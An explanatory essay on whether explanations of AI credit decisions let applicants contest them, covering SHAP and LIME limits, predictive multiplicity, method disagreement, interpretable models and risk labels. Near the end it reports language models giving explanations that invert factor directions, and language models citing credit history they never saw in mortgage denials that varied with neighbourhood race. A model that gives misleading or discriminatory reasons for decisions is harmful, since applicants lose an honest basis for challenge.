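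The theorem limits what SHAP can guarantee, but SHAP might still be accurate for some real credit models, since training might produce well-behaved networks. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approvals. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and plain slopes, which the theorem doesn't cover because they are not complete, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but there was no way to know in advance when they would. A slope is reliable for a sufficiently small change, but a person deciding whether to save another thousand needs to know the effect of a larger one.

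Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that running a model repeatedly can reveal how it responds to changes in its inputs. Suppose the model's output cannot change faster than some known limit, and someone wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. In their example, with ten features changing together, about 20,000 runs would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. By the same formula, a single feature needs only five runs. A person could therefore test one specific suspicion with few runs, but mapping the model's behaviour for inputs close to hers would take many more.

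Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extended the negative results beyond attributions. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs, on a sample of other people, that the applicant's score alone would allow. They proved that SHAP values, slopes, imperfect anchors and ordinary counterfactuals are uninformative for sufficiently complex sets of models. (The proof for SHAP concerns decision trees of unlimited depth, so the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is more direct evidence for networks.) Even if a thousand refused applicants pooled their explanations, they could not rule out any further pattern with certainty.

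Two kinds of explanation are informative even if the applicant isn't told how complex the model is. One is an anchor with a precision of exactly 1, because everyone it covers gets the same decision. The other is the closest possible counterfactual, because everyone more similar to the applicant than the counterfactual is must get the same decision as she did. In practice, however, search programs find a close counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the closest. Other explanations can become informative if the applicant knows something about the model's complexity, such as a limit on a tree's depth or on how fast a score can change.

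This standard of proof is stricter than the one people use in disputes. Günther and colleagues ask what an explanation excludes with certainty. They leave open whether many explanations together could make some conclusions highly probable, which would often be enough for a regulator looking for discrimination. But the test for "informative" is easy to pass, because an explanation only has to exclude something, even if that doesn't help Dana.

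Some researchers have responded by changing the properties they require of attribution methods. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops completeness as too restrictive, keeps linearity, and builds attributions from very simple functions whose explanation is obvious. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem therefore doesn't apply to the method, but that doesn't make the method reliable.

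*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves another limit on these explanations, and the proof has been checked by computer. When two features carry almost the same information, one good model may rely mostly on the first and an equally good model mostly on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change from one model to the other, unless it doesn't rank those two features against each other. Dana's main reason could therefore change when the bank retrains its network, even if her data and score stay the same.

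A listed factor may also have no connection with default. Suppose month-end balances predict default, but also depend on whether wages arrive before or after the end of the month. A good model will use payday to correct the balance, even if people paid early and people paid late default equally often. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such features suppressor variables and cites proofs that SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations give them importance. A letter that listed payday as a reason would describe the model correctly but mislead Dana into thinking that payday is linked to default.

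### Why an odd explanation does not show a wrong decision

An absurd-looking explanation may not help Dana contest the bank's decision. According to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026), if the bank's explanation of its model defies common sense, and the common sense is correct, then something has gone wrong. But the paper proves that the mistake need not be in her case.

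They distinguish four levels at which a decision can be open to challenge:

| Level | What has gone wrong | For Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | The decision doesn't match the fact the bank wanted to predict | She would have repaid |
| Epistemic | The decision doesn't match the true risk for people with her features | People with her true record default rarely enough to pass the threshold |
| Somewhere contestable | The decision about some similar person is wrong | That person may not be Dana |
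| Somewhere inaccurate | The score of some similar person is wrong | Perhaps no decision is affected |

If her data are correct, an epistemic error implies the two levels of error below it, but neither of those implies an epistemic error. Nearly every model is inaccurate somewhere, so showing that a particular model is inaccurate somewhere is a weak argument.

Their counterexamples use an invented model with one feature. The true chance of repaying equals the feature, and the lender approves anyone it believes has a chance above 0.5. The model doubles the feature up to 0.5 and makes its estimate fall again after that:

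| Person | True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Right decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.20 | 0.40 | refuse | refuse |
| Ben | 0.26 | 0.52 | refuse | approve |
| Carla | 0.60 | 0.80 | approve | approve |

A counterfactual explanation shows Ana that Ben, who is almost identical to her, gets approved. She objects, correctly, that such similar people should get the same decision. One of the two decisions must be wrong, but the error is Ben's approval. (The names are added here, and Ben's figure is slightly higher than the original, which falls exactly on the threshold.)

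Near Carla, LIME shows that a higher value lowers the model's estimate of the chance of repaying. Her intuition that a higher value raises the chance is correct, and the model has the direction wrong. But the model correctly approves everyone within 0.1 of her, so the conflict between her intuition and the explanation proves only that some of the model's estimates are wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove a similar result for anchors that conflict with what an expert regards as a sufficient reason.

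They also found a clash of this kind in real data. A deep decision tree they trained on a public set of 1,000 German loan records refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344, but would have approved her if she had asked for 38 more. The two decisions are hard to defend together, but the explanation doesn't show which one is wrong. The tree was also a poor model. It was right 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time.

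Intuitions are often wrong. Treating a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old is reasonable if only the 18-year-old can legally sign a loan agreement. In the small network, an address change lowers the predicted risk for someone who has missed no payments, which sounds odd but could be a real pattern.

### Evidence that could reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that a lender should find persuasive by its own standards: conflicting predictions from equally good models, wrong data, and relevant facts that the model did not use.

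The disagreement is what the field calls predictive multiplicity. A bank that trains its network again with different random starting weights will get a model that performs about as well overall but decides some cases differently. Suppose it trains 100 such models and 30 of them approve Dana. If her record warrants a refusal, those 30 are wrong. If it warrants an approval, the other 70 are wrong. Either way, a model drawn at random from this process has at least a 0.3 chance of deciding her case wrongly:

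$$P(\text{wrong}) \ge \min\{P(\text{approve}),\ P(\text{refuse})\}$$

Dana could understand this number without knowing anything about the network, which makes it attractive. But it means less than it seems to.

The 0.3 is the chance of error before the bank draws its model. By the time Dana complains, the bank has drawn one that refuses her. If her record warrants a refusal, that model is right about her, and the errors are all in the 30 models that the bank didn't use. So the bound does not mean that her refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong. It shows that an arbitrary choice of model could have settled her case, which seems a good reason for a person to review the decision, but not enough by itself to reverse it.

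The theorem also assumes that the bank's model is a random draw. If the bank has good reason to think its model is better than the other 99, the others are no longer equally likely to be right. The theorem assumes that the data are correct, too. If Dana's record wrongly shows a missed payment, all 100 models may reject her, and the bound is then zero. The same can happen if all the models learned the same mistake from the same training data, so a low bound is not evidence that the decision was right.

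Sampling adds some error. If 30 of 100 models approve the applicant, the true share could be from about 0.2 to 0.4. Small samples also tend to underestimate the bound. If the true share is 0.3 and the bank trains only two models, the estimate is 0.5 when they disagree, which happens 42% of the time, and 0 when they agree, so it averages 0.21. A bank could also lower the estimate by training models that hardly differ, so Freiesleben and colleagues want it to sample from all the plausible, high-performing models without looking at the applicant's features.

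Seeing the scores would also help Dana. Suppose the threshold were 0.08. If the 100 models put her between 0.078 and 0.082, their estimates of her risk are close and she is a borderline case. If the scores range from 0.02 to 0.30, the bank doesn't know how risky she is. Both ranges could produce the same 30 approvals, but the wider one gives her a much better argument.

Decisions based on wrong data are simpler to contest. If Dana proves that her record was wrong, and the model approves her on the corrected one, the refusal should be overturned. This assumes that the model decides correctly when it has correct data. A bank could deny this, but it would then have to explain why it uses the model. Freiesleben and colleagues propose letting people see the data used about them and run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs, which they call what-if access.

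People can also contest a decision with facts the model didn't have. A student whose work was flagged by cheating-detection software can show drafts and a version history, and a professor can consider them even though they weren't part of the software's input. Dana might have a hospital letter explaining why she missed the payment. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle that a decision should rest on all the available evidence. They prove that using more features never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, if the models are the best possible for their features.

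The proof counts every error equally, which works only if the threshold is one half. Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 0.08, and the original features give everyone in a group a 7% risk. The bank approves them all and is wrong about the 7% who default. New evidence splits the group evenly into people with a 4% risk and people with a 10% risk. The bank now refuses the second half, 90% of whom would have repaid, and its overall error rate rises from 7% to 47%. By the bank's priorities this is still an improvement, because a threshold of 0.08 implies that one default costs as much as turning away 11.5 good customers. The principle therefore still holds if errors are weighted by their cost to the bank, but it does not guarantee that fewer people get a wrong decision.

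Someone must also work out how much the hospital letter changes Dana's risk, and the bank has no model that takes the letter into account. In practice she would have to persuade an official, and the outcome would depend on that official's judgement.

### Letting people question the model

Counterfactual explanations are rather more useful for contesting a decision on ethical grounds, which Freiesleben and colleagues set aside. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers turned down for low-skill service jobs after personality tests. Suppose that he would have got an interview with better test results. Günther and colleagues' theorem implies that we may learn nothing from this about how the model treats anyone else, but Behm can contest the decision without knowing that, because the counterfactual shows that the test results made the difference in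 his own case. He would still have to show that his illness caused the results and had little bearing on the work. If his race had made the difference instead, the counterfactual alone could be enough.

It can be hard to get the counterfactual that would reveal discrimination. An employer could truthfully tell Behm only that he would have got the job with a doctorate. Discrimination can also depend on a combination of traits, much as Dana's refusal did. Huang and Grote describe a model that would still have rejected an applicant if she had been white, or if she had been a man, but would have interviewed her if she had been both. Checking each trait separately would miss this. With ten yes-or-no traits that the employer must not use, there are 1,023 combinations to check.

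Counterfactuals can also help someone argue that a generally accurate model fails in their case, but only if they know enough about the subject. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have done so if he weren't vegan. The pattern is reasonable because vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. To use the counterfactual, he has to know how diet, iron, anaemia and his illness are connected. For plain data errors, showing people their records works better than any counterfactual, as Huang and Grote argued in the mortgage case.

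Huang and Grote propose letting people put their own questions to the model, a limited number of times. Behm could ask about the personality test and then about his race, and the employer could no longer choose the most harmless answer for him. Questions are limited because someone with unlimited queries could reconstruct the model or infer other people's private data. Because many applicants wouldn't know what to ask, Huang and Grote would also provide case workers who know the law, the subject and earlier disputes.

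The theorems suggest that even a small allowance of queries could be useful, because each query gives an exact answer about one alternative set of facts, without a baseline or a straight-line approximation. Dana would need two queries to learn that removing either fact reverses her refusal. Ten queries would not be enough to search for an unknown problem among 291 features, so the scheme works best for people who already suspect what the problem is.

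Critics object that human decision-makers don't have to explain this much. A loan officer who rejects an applicant would give a sentence or two of explanation and wouldn't answer a series of hypothetical questions. Huang and Grote discuss this objection, citing Zerilli and colleagues (2019) among others. On this view, requiring institutions to explain machine decisions more fully than human ones is a double standard that could distort how they are set up. An office might, for instance, keep a less accurate human procedure because it carries fewer duties. Answering hypothetical questions may also expose business secrets, and well-off applicants may be better at using the answers to game the model.

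Huang and Grote reply that the critics' alternatives also have drawbacks. Outside bodies could certify that models are safe, or researchers could assess their overall effects on society, but neither would give Behm a way to challenge his own rejection. This is only a partial answer, because they don't say how serious a drawback is acceptable.

Freiesleben and colleagues' example of the professor suggests that a right to submit further evidence restores something automation removed, since people who decide cases can listen to new facts and change their minds, while a model with fixed inputs can't. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that borrowers in the EU need a legal justification of the decision as well as a technical explanation. The law often expects something close to this from human officials, so it is hard to call the requirement a double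 standard.

Query access does go beyond what anyone could ask of a loan officer, but mainly because a loan officer can't decide the same case again as if for the first time. A bank can re-run its model on a changed record with very little computation. The objection is stronger against measuring predictive multiplicity, which requires training many versions of the model. Revolut's largest network took about two weeks to pre-train, so pre-training 100 versions from scratch would take nearly four years on the same machines. A bank could avoid most of that work by reusing the pre-trained part and varying only the final training, but all 100 models would then share any mistakes in that part.

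## Tests of explanation methods and of simpler models

The theorems show how explanations can fail for some possible models. Experiments measure how often these failures occur with ordinary models and real records, and test whether a simpler model would avoid them.

### How often explanation methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) ran six explanation methods on the same predictions. Two were LIME and SHAP, and the other four used the model's gradients, which measure how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. Their data included seven facts about each of 4,937 US defendants, along with the risk level COMPAS gave each one, and twenty facts about each of 1,000 German loan applicants.

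The six methods can be paired in 15 ways. For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of these pairs had a negative rank correlation for some people, meaning that the features one method ranked near the top tended to be near the bottom for the other. The methods generally disagreed more on the German loans, perhaps because twenty features can be ordered in many more ways than seven. They also disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression, the formula behind many points tables.

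The team also interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often met such conflicts at work. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. In a separate survey, practitioners looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which to rely on. In 86% of the responses they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

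Newer tests on credit data had similar results. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, used a public set of 32,581 loan applications and a model that combines four sets of decision trees with a neural network. They ranked the features by average importance, using SHAP on 100 applicants and LIME on 50. The two top-ten lists shared eight features, but the two top-three lists shared only one. Owning a home ranked first with LIME and eleventh with SHAP. Because these rankings are based on averages, they don't show how often a single applicant's main reason would differ between the two methods.

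The same feature could also push the score in opposite directions for different applicants. Income pushed it one way for 53% of applicants and the other way for the rest. Some of this variation is probably genuine, because a high income can mean different things with a small loan and a large one, just as an address change did in the two-unit network. But the variation means that nobody can guess from general knowledge whether income raised or lowered Dana's score.

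*XALIGN* (2026) reports that, on the German loan data, LIME and two versions of SHAP sometimes differ on whether a given range of values counts for or against an applicant. LIME can also give different results when run twice on the same person, because it compares that person with randomly generated examples. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's results for the same person varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's.

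*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that the methods often calculate different quantities, so "it would be strange if they agreed". On this view, disagreement means something only if both methods explain the same output and use the same baseline. This is right about the methods. In Dana's small network, LIME gave her missed payment both 1.5 and 2.4 points, and both were correct. But when a bank lists "principal reasons" in a refusal letter, it doesn't say which quantity it calculated.

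*AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared attribution methods on tabular data and found that none was consistently best, so a bank cannot simply adopt the best one. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the network so that the methods agree more. That would spare the bank a difficult choice between methods, but two methods can agree on a reason that does not help the applicant.

### When the bank chooses the explanation

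Disagreement between explanation methods matters more when the person choosing the explanation has a stake in the outcome. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. An engineer looking for a fault in her own model wants the most revealing explanation, but a bank explaining a refusal to an applicant who may challenge it has a reason to prefer an explanation that gives the applicant no grounds to do so.

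To catch the bank doing this, an examiner would need a standard for calling one plausible explanation less correct than another. With a human witness, there is a fact about what she saw, and questioning can expose a false account. Bordt and colleagues argue that the examiner has no such standard for a complicated model, because it generally has no single "true internal reason" for an output. The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings and the comparison group, and it can also choose among equally accurate models whose explanations may differ.

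Their experiments suggest that this leaves a lot of room:

- With a common type of black-box model, each applicant in the German loan data had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations.
- They generated counterfactuals for a typical applicant from a tree-based model. Fewer than half also worked for a logistic regression that had reached the same decision.
- On medical data, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could give quite different explanations for a patient on whom they agreed.
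- SHAP explanations of a tumour classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

An explanation can also misstate what a model uses, but the bank doesn't need a false explanation if it can choose an accurate one that suits it. Bordt and colleagues answer the objection that the methods measure different things in the same way, saying that the bank chooses which thing to measure.

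The argument shows what a bank could do, but it is not evidence that banks do it. A regulator could narrow the bank's choices by fixing the method and the comparison group in advance, although the bank would still choose the model. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a society that wanted to leave the bank no discretion would have to forbid black-box models and require interpretable or otherwise constrained ones.

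### How lenders turn a score into reasons

US rules let lenders choose how to select the reasons in a refusal letter. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, analyse a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed and the company later tried to patent. It has four steps:

1. Group related features into factors that a letter can name, such as "credit history".
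2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Use SHAP, with that profile as the baseline, to divide the gap between the applicant's total and the profile's total among the factors.
4. List the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be someone who barely passed, because the applicant wants to know where she fell short. The procedure allows this, but the bank's researchers used a favourable profile in their example, at the 75th percentile on each predictor.

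Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how much an explanation depends on the comparison group, even when everyone in that group only just passed. They simulated credit files, trained a tree-based model and refused the riskiest 20%. In each of five runs, they explained 400 refusals twice. They compared each refused applicant first with 50 approved people from a band just below the risk cutoff, then with the 50 people in that band whom the model treated as most similar to the applicant. The leading reason changed for 32% of the applicants. It changed for only about 7% when they kept the comparison people the same and replaced the model with the true risk formula, so in this simulation the choice of comparison group affected the leading reason far more than the model's errors did.

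In the most extreme case of its kind, the applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of her available credit. The first comparison group also used 53% on average, so her leading reason was the delinquency. Everyone in the second group had a delinquency but they used only 27% of their credit, so her leading reason became credit use. Both answers are true, and a bank using a neural network would also have to choose between them, though the model here was not a network.

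Dividing a score among factors can also hide the one that matters most. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy credit use together raise an applicant's total by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. SHAP splits the joint effect, giving 2 to each factor, so a letter with room for two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. Suppose also (this is not in the original example) that the lender refuses anyone whose total is more than 6 above the reference profile's:

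| What the applicant gets corrected | Total above the reference | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.5 | refuse |
| Delinquency | 6.5 | refuse |
| Inquiries | 7.0 | refuse |
| Credit use | 5.5 | approve |

If the bank had recorded her credit use wrongly, that error alone would have caused the refusal. The letter would give her no reason to check that record, and correcting either of the facts the letter names would not change the decision.

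Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one would solve this problem but create another. If a penalty applies whenever *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor would be counted as contributing to it. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose a replacement rule.

Tests of whether an explanation is faithful to the model can conflict too. One test keeps only the factors the explanation names and measures how much of the result remains. Another removes those factors and measures how much of the result is lost. In the example, keeping only delinquency and inquiries preserves 5.5 of the 9.5, while keeping only delinquency and credit use preserves 3, so the letter the bank sent does better on the first test. Removing delinquency and inquiries takes away 5.5, while removing delinquency and credit use takes away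 7, so the letter the bank didn't send does better on the second. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A bank's report that its reasons "passed a faithfulness test" therefore tells the reader little unless the bank also says which test it used and why that test suits a refusal letter.

### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should avoid this problem by using models that people can read. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, so a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If one explanation in ten is wrong, the person who receives one can't tell whether hers is correct. This argument applies well to LIME, which approximates the model, but less well to a counterfactual, which can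 be exactly true of the one change it describes.

Rudin's more practical arguments apply to both. An official who can read a model can see what it leaves out. COMPAS, for example, does not count the seriousness of the current crime, and judges who don't know this can't adjust for it properly. Complicated scores also invite clerical errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and if staff mistype 1% of them independently, the chance of at least one error on a form is

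$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73$$

Rudin's most disputed claim is that readable models are often as accurate as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful, named features. The main example is a machine-learned list of rules that predicts arrest within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates on records from Broward County, Florida, were similar to those of COMPAS.

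Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Some institutions have chosen interpretable models anyway. Amsterdam built one for welfare, and Germany has a published credit score. But a rule like Rudin's would have little effect on lenders in general if black boxes are usually more accurate.

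### How much accuracy readable models lose

On credit data, the simplest models do seem to lose some. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which ensembles, which combine many models, consistently gained 3 to 5 AUC points (an AUC point is 0.01). Pratama and Tseng found a larger gap when they tested their models on 6,517 applications held back from training:

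| Model | AUC | Good payers refused (of 5,095) | Defaulters approved (of 1,422) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees and network combined | 0.954 | 40 | 364 |
| Random forest (many trees) | 0.940 | 44 | 370 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.936 | 22 | 410 |
| Best single neural network | 0.931 | 80 | 401 |
| Logistic regression | 0.866 | 570 | 473 |

Logistic regression rejected seven times as many good payers as the network and still let through more defaulters. This is limited evidence against Rudin's claim because the regression was basic. It gave each numerical input a single straight-line effect, whereas a credit analyst building a points table would usually divide income or age into bands, each with its own points. The network also did worse than both tree models, so these results are a poor argument for networks in particular.

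An additive model is a fairer rival. It replaces the straight lines with a separate curve for each feature,

$$z = g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + \dots + g_k(x_k),$$

and anyone can plot the curves and read off what each fact contributed. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, collected 143 papers that had tried both kinds of model on a total of 430 datasets. Neither was consistently better on the usual measures. Networks tended to do better with more data and more features, though their advantage shrank over the years. The review covers many fields besides lending, and its search ended in November 2024.

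*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. The best average results came from recent pretrained networks, notably TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, used with fixed weights and no tuning. Their gains were largest where data were scarce or defaults rare. Earlier studies had mostly found that boosted trees outperformed networks on this kind of data, so Rudin's claim is harder to defend for credit scoring than it was in 2018. It probably still holds for some datasets, and the paper itself cites several interpretable methods that lose little accuracy.

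A standard pretrained network learns general patterns from large collections of tables, many of them artificial. To score Dana, it takes as input both her record and the bank's table of past customers and their outcomes. The bank could therefore measure the influence of any past customer on her score by deleting that row and running the network again, without retraining. Some versions look up only the past customers most relevant to each applicant, which is closer to a list of precedents than anything an ordinary network offers, although how the network uses those cases is still opaque.

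Rudin's claim also applied only to named features. The networks at Nubank and Revolut take raw transactions as input, which somebody would have to turn into features before a readable model could use them.

### What one AUC point means for applicants

The 1.25% relative gain from Nubank's network would raise an AUC of 0.80 to 0.81. To see what that means for applicants, suppose that defaulters' scores and good payers' scores each follow a bell curve with the same spread, and that the bank sets its threshold to catch 70% of defaulters. The share of good payers it refuses is then

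$$1 - \Phi\big(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}) - 0.524\big),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the area under the standard bell curve up to a point. This comes to 25.3% for an AUC of 0.80 and 23.7% for 0.81. Out of 100,000 good payers, the less accurate model wrongly refuses about 1,600 more.

The number of good payers a model refuses depends heavily on the threshold. Pratama and Tseng's combined model beat the random forest by 1.4 AUC points, but it refused only 4 fewer good payers out of 5,095, or about 80 per 100,000, and caught 6 more defaulters. They conclude that choosing the threshold well would help a lender more than further work on the model. XGBoost had a lower AUC than the random forest but refused the fewest good payers of any model, because its threshold let more defaulters through.

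These figures allow a rough comparison between accuracy and contestability. Suppose the model with an AUC of 0.80 is readable and the one with 0.81 is not. The readable model wrongly refuses 25,300 good payers instead of 23,700. If reading it let an extra 1,600 of them, about 6%, get their refusals reversed, the two models would leave the same number wrongly refused. It is unclear whether 6% is realistic, because many good payers have accurate records that resemble those of defaulters, and reading the model would give them nothing to correct.

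A bank can't easily count these people either. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that lenders usually see repayment only from customers they accepted. When a bank wrongly refuses an applicant, it has no record showing that she would have repaid.

### Networks in which a fact can count only one way

Some constraints make a network's scores easier to contest without making the network fully readable. One such constraint forces the score to move in only one direction as a feature rises. Rudin puts such models at the "lightly constrained" end of a range that runs to full transparency.

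The simplest way to build one is to forbid negative weights on every path from the feature to the score, and to use a curve $f$ that never falls. More missed payments then raise some hidden units or leave them alone, and those units in turn can only raise the score. The two-unit network breaks this rule because its second unit, $h_2$, makes an address change lower the score for people with no missed payments. Without that unit, the formula becomes

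$$z = -1 + 2\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

| Missed payments | Address changes | Original risk score | One-way risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

This helps Dana because her score can't get worse if she gets a wrongly recorded missed payment or address change removed, whatever else is in her file. In the original network, such a correction could have lowered her score. She also knows whether each fact helps or hurts her without needing an attribution, so the impossibility theorem about directions is no longer an obstacle.

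It doesn't make her score traceable to single facts, because the network still refuses her only because of the two combined. With a clean record as the baseline, SHAP now gives each fact exactly 1 point, so the bank would have to break a tie to name a main reason.

The constraint also prevents some confusing reason codes. In Sudjianto and Burakov's extreme case, the applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old. When she was compared with the first group, whose oldest accounts averaged under seven years, the age of her credit file was still the second-largest factor against her. A letter with two reasons would have told her that the length of her credit history counted against her. If a longer history could only lower the score, it could never count against her when she was compared with someone with a shorter one.

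But this reflects how Sudjianto and Burakov built their simulated world, where among people who use a lot of their credit, those with newer files are less risky. A one-way constraint would have made the model wrong about such people. A bank that adds one assumes that the odd patterns in its data are mostly noise. In the small network, a one-way constraint raises the score of someone who has moved but missed no payments from 0.12 to 0.27. At this lender's threshold of 0.5 she is approved either way, but at a threshold of 0.2 the constraint would get her refused.

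### Reading the network's internals

Another approach is to look inside the network for patterns that a person can name. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the values of many hidden units as a longer list in which only a few entries are active at once. Researchers hope that each entry stands for one recognisable pattern, such as "recently moved and behind on payments".

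*XNNTab* (2025) builds this into a network for tabular data, which makes its predictions directly from the patterns. That is better than inspecting an ordinary network afterwards, because the patterns on the list are the ones that produce the score. Deciding what each pattern means is still difficult, because a pattern that is active for most people who have moved and fallen behind may also be active for people who have done neither. *XNNTab* also describes an earlier network, InterpreTabNet, that relies on a language model to interpret what the network has learned.

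A convincing test would switch off a named pattern for one applicant, check that her score changes as the explanation predicts, and repeat this for thousands of applicants. Such evidence is hard to find for credit scores. For now, these tools look more useful to a bank's engineers than to someone disputing a refusal.

### Explanations written by language models

Few applicants could understand a list of attributions, so some developers have a language model rewrite it as a few plain sentences. Pratama and Tseng built a system like this and checked its output for one applicant, a 34-year-old renter who earned 92,000 a year and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The predicted risk of default was 94%.

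| Factor | Contribution to risk | What the written explanation said |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.33 | nothing |
| Renting | +0.12 | raises risk |
| Business purpose | −0.07 | raises risk |
| Income | −0.06 | raises risk |
| Age | −0.01 | raises risk |

The text read well, but it left out the main reason and got three directions wrong. Pratama and Tseng suspect that the language model relied on general assumptions about borrowers instead of the numbers it was given. We can't tell from one case how often such errors happen. The language model was also tiny by current standards, with 2.7 billion parameters, and a better one would probably copy the signs correctly more often.

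The errors are also easy to catch. Pratama and Tseng propose checking automatically that every factor in the text was on the list, that each factor's direction matches, and that the top factor appears. If the text fails, the bank can send a fixed template instead. These checks only compare the text with the attributions, so even a paragraph that matches them exactly still depends on the baseline.

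The problem is worse when the language model also makes the decision, because there may then be no separate calculation to check its reasons against. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) had language models decide real US mortgage applications and choose denial reasons from a list. Each application came in two versions, one placing the home in a mostly White neighbourhood and the other in a minority neighbourhood. Some denials cited the applicant's credit history, although the models had received no credit information and could only have guessed at it from the neighbourhood.

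One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, also cited the applicant's debt-to-income ratio slightly less often in some of the minority versions. For Black neighbourhoods in Illinois, for example, it cited the ratio in 78.4% of cases instead of 83.3%. The application data supported this reason more directly than any other, but other reasons had partly displaced it.

An applicant refused for her "credit history" in this way would have a strong case, since the lender never looked at it. But if she had only the letter, she would probably check her credit report. To find the real problem, she would need to see what information the model received.

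## Experiments on what people make of scores, colour bands and stated reasons

The model gave Dana a score of 0.09, but the clerk who opens her file may see only an amber square and have to guess how risky "amber" is. Researchers have tested how officials make such guesses and what people think of the reasons they get for a refusal.

### From a probability to a colour

Anyone with enough past cases can check predicted probabilities against what happened. If the scores are accurate, about 9 in 100 people who score 0.09 will default. But even a probability doesn't show whether equally good models would give the same person a similar score.

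A decile gives only a person's rank. The software sorts everyone by score, divides them into ten equal groups and numbers the groups from 1 to 10. Suppose 30 of a bank's 1,000 customers will default, and the model puts 15 of them in the riskiest tenth. Everyone in that group gets a 10, yet 85% of them will repay. If a recession doubled every customer's risk, everyone's decile would stay the same.

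Someone has to choose cut-off points to turn scores into labels such as "high risk" or traffic-light colours. With a single cut-off at 0.50, people who score 0.49 and 0.51 get different colours although their risks are almost equal, and people who score 0.51 get the same colour as those who score 0.95, who should default nearly twice as often.

A colour can also lead people to confuse the size of a risk with what to do about it. *Clinical decision making and risk appraisal using electronic risk assessment tools*, an interview study of GPs, discusses a 3% threshold for urgent cancer referrals. At that level, 97 of 100 patients do not have cancer, so a red light would mean "refer this patient", not "this patient is probably ill".

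The designer of a gauge chooses the ends of its scale, and that choice affects how high a score looks. Dana's 0.09 is near the bottom of a dial that runs from 0 to 1, but close to the middle of one that runs from 0 to 0.20. A gauge can still seem to keep more detail, because its needle can point anywhere on the scale.

Some systems assign colours by rank. *AI-Based Delirium Risk Prediction Compared With the Validated 4AT-Score Screening Tool* describes a hospital display with a red icon for patients at or above the 95th percentile of risk, a yellow one for the 85th to 94th, and no icon for the rest. A nurse can't tell from the colour alone how likely delirium is. Staff can click on the icon, or on the empty space, to see the patient's data.

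### How officials interpret a risk label

In *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023) tested how US court staff turn a risk label back into a probability. Their 309 participants, mostly probation officers, read about Michael, a 15-year-old facing a first charge of simple assault. The researchers randomly varied only his race and risk label. Participants estimated the chance that he would commit another crime within a year, and did the same for a youth about whom they knew only the label.

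| Risk label | Average estimate for Michael | Average estimate from the label alone |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17% | 18% |
| Moderate | 37% | 37% |
| High | 51% | 61% |
| Very high | 55% | 73% |

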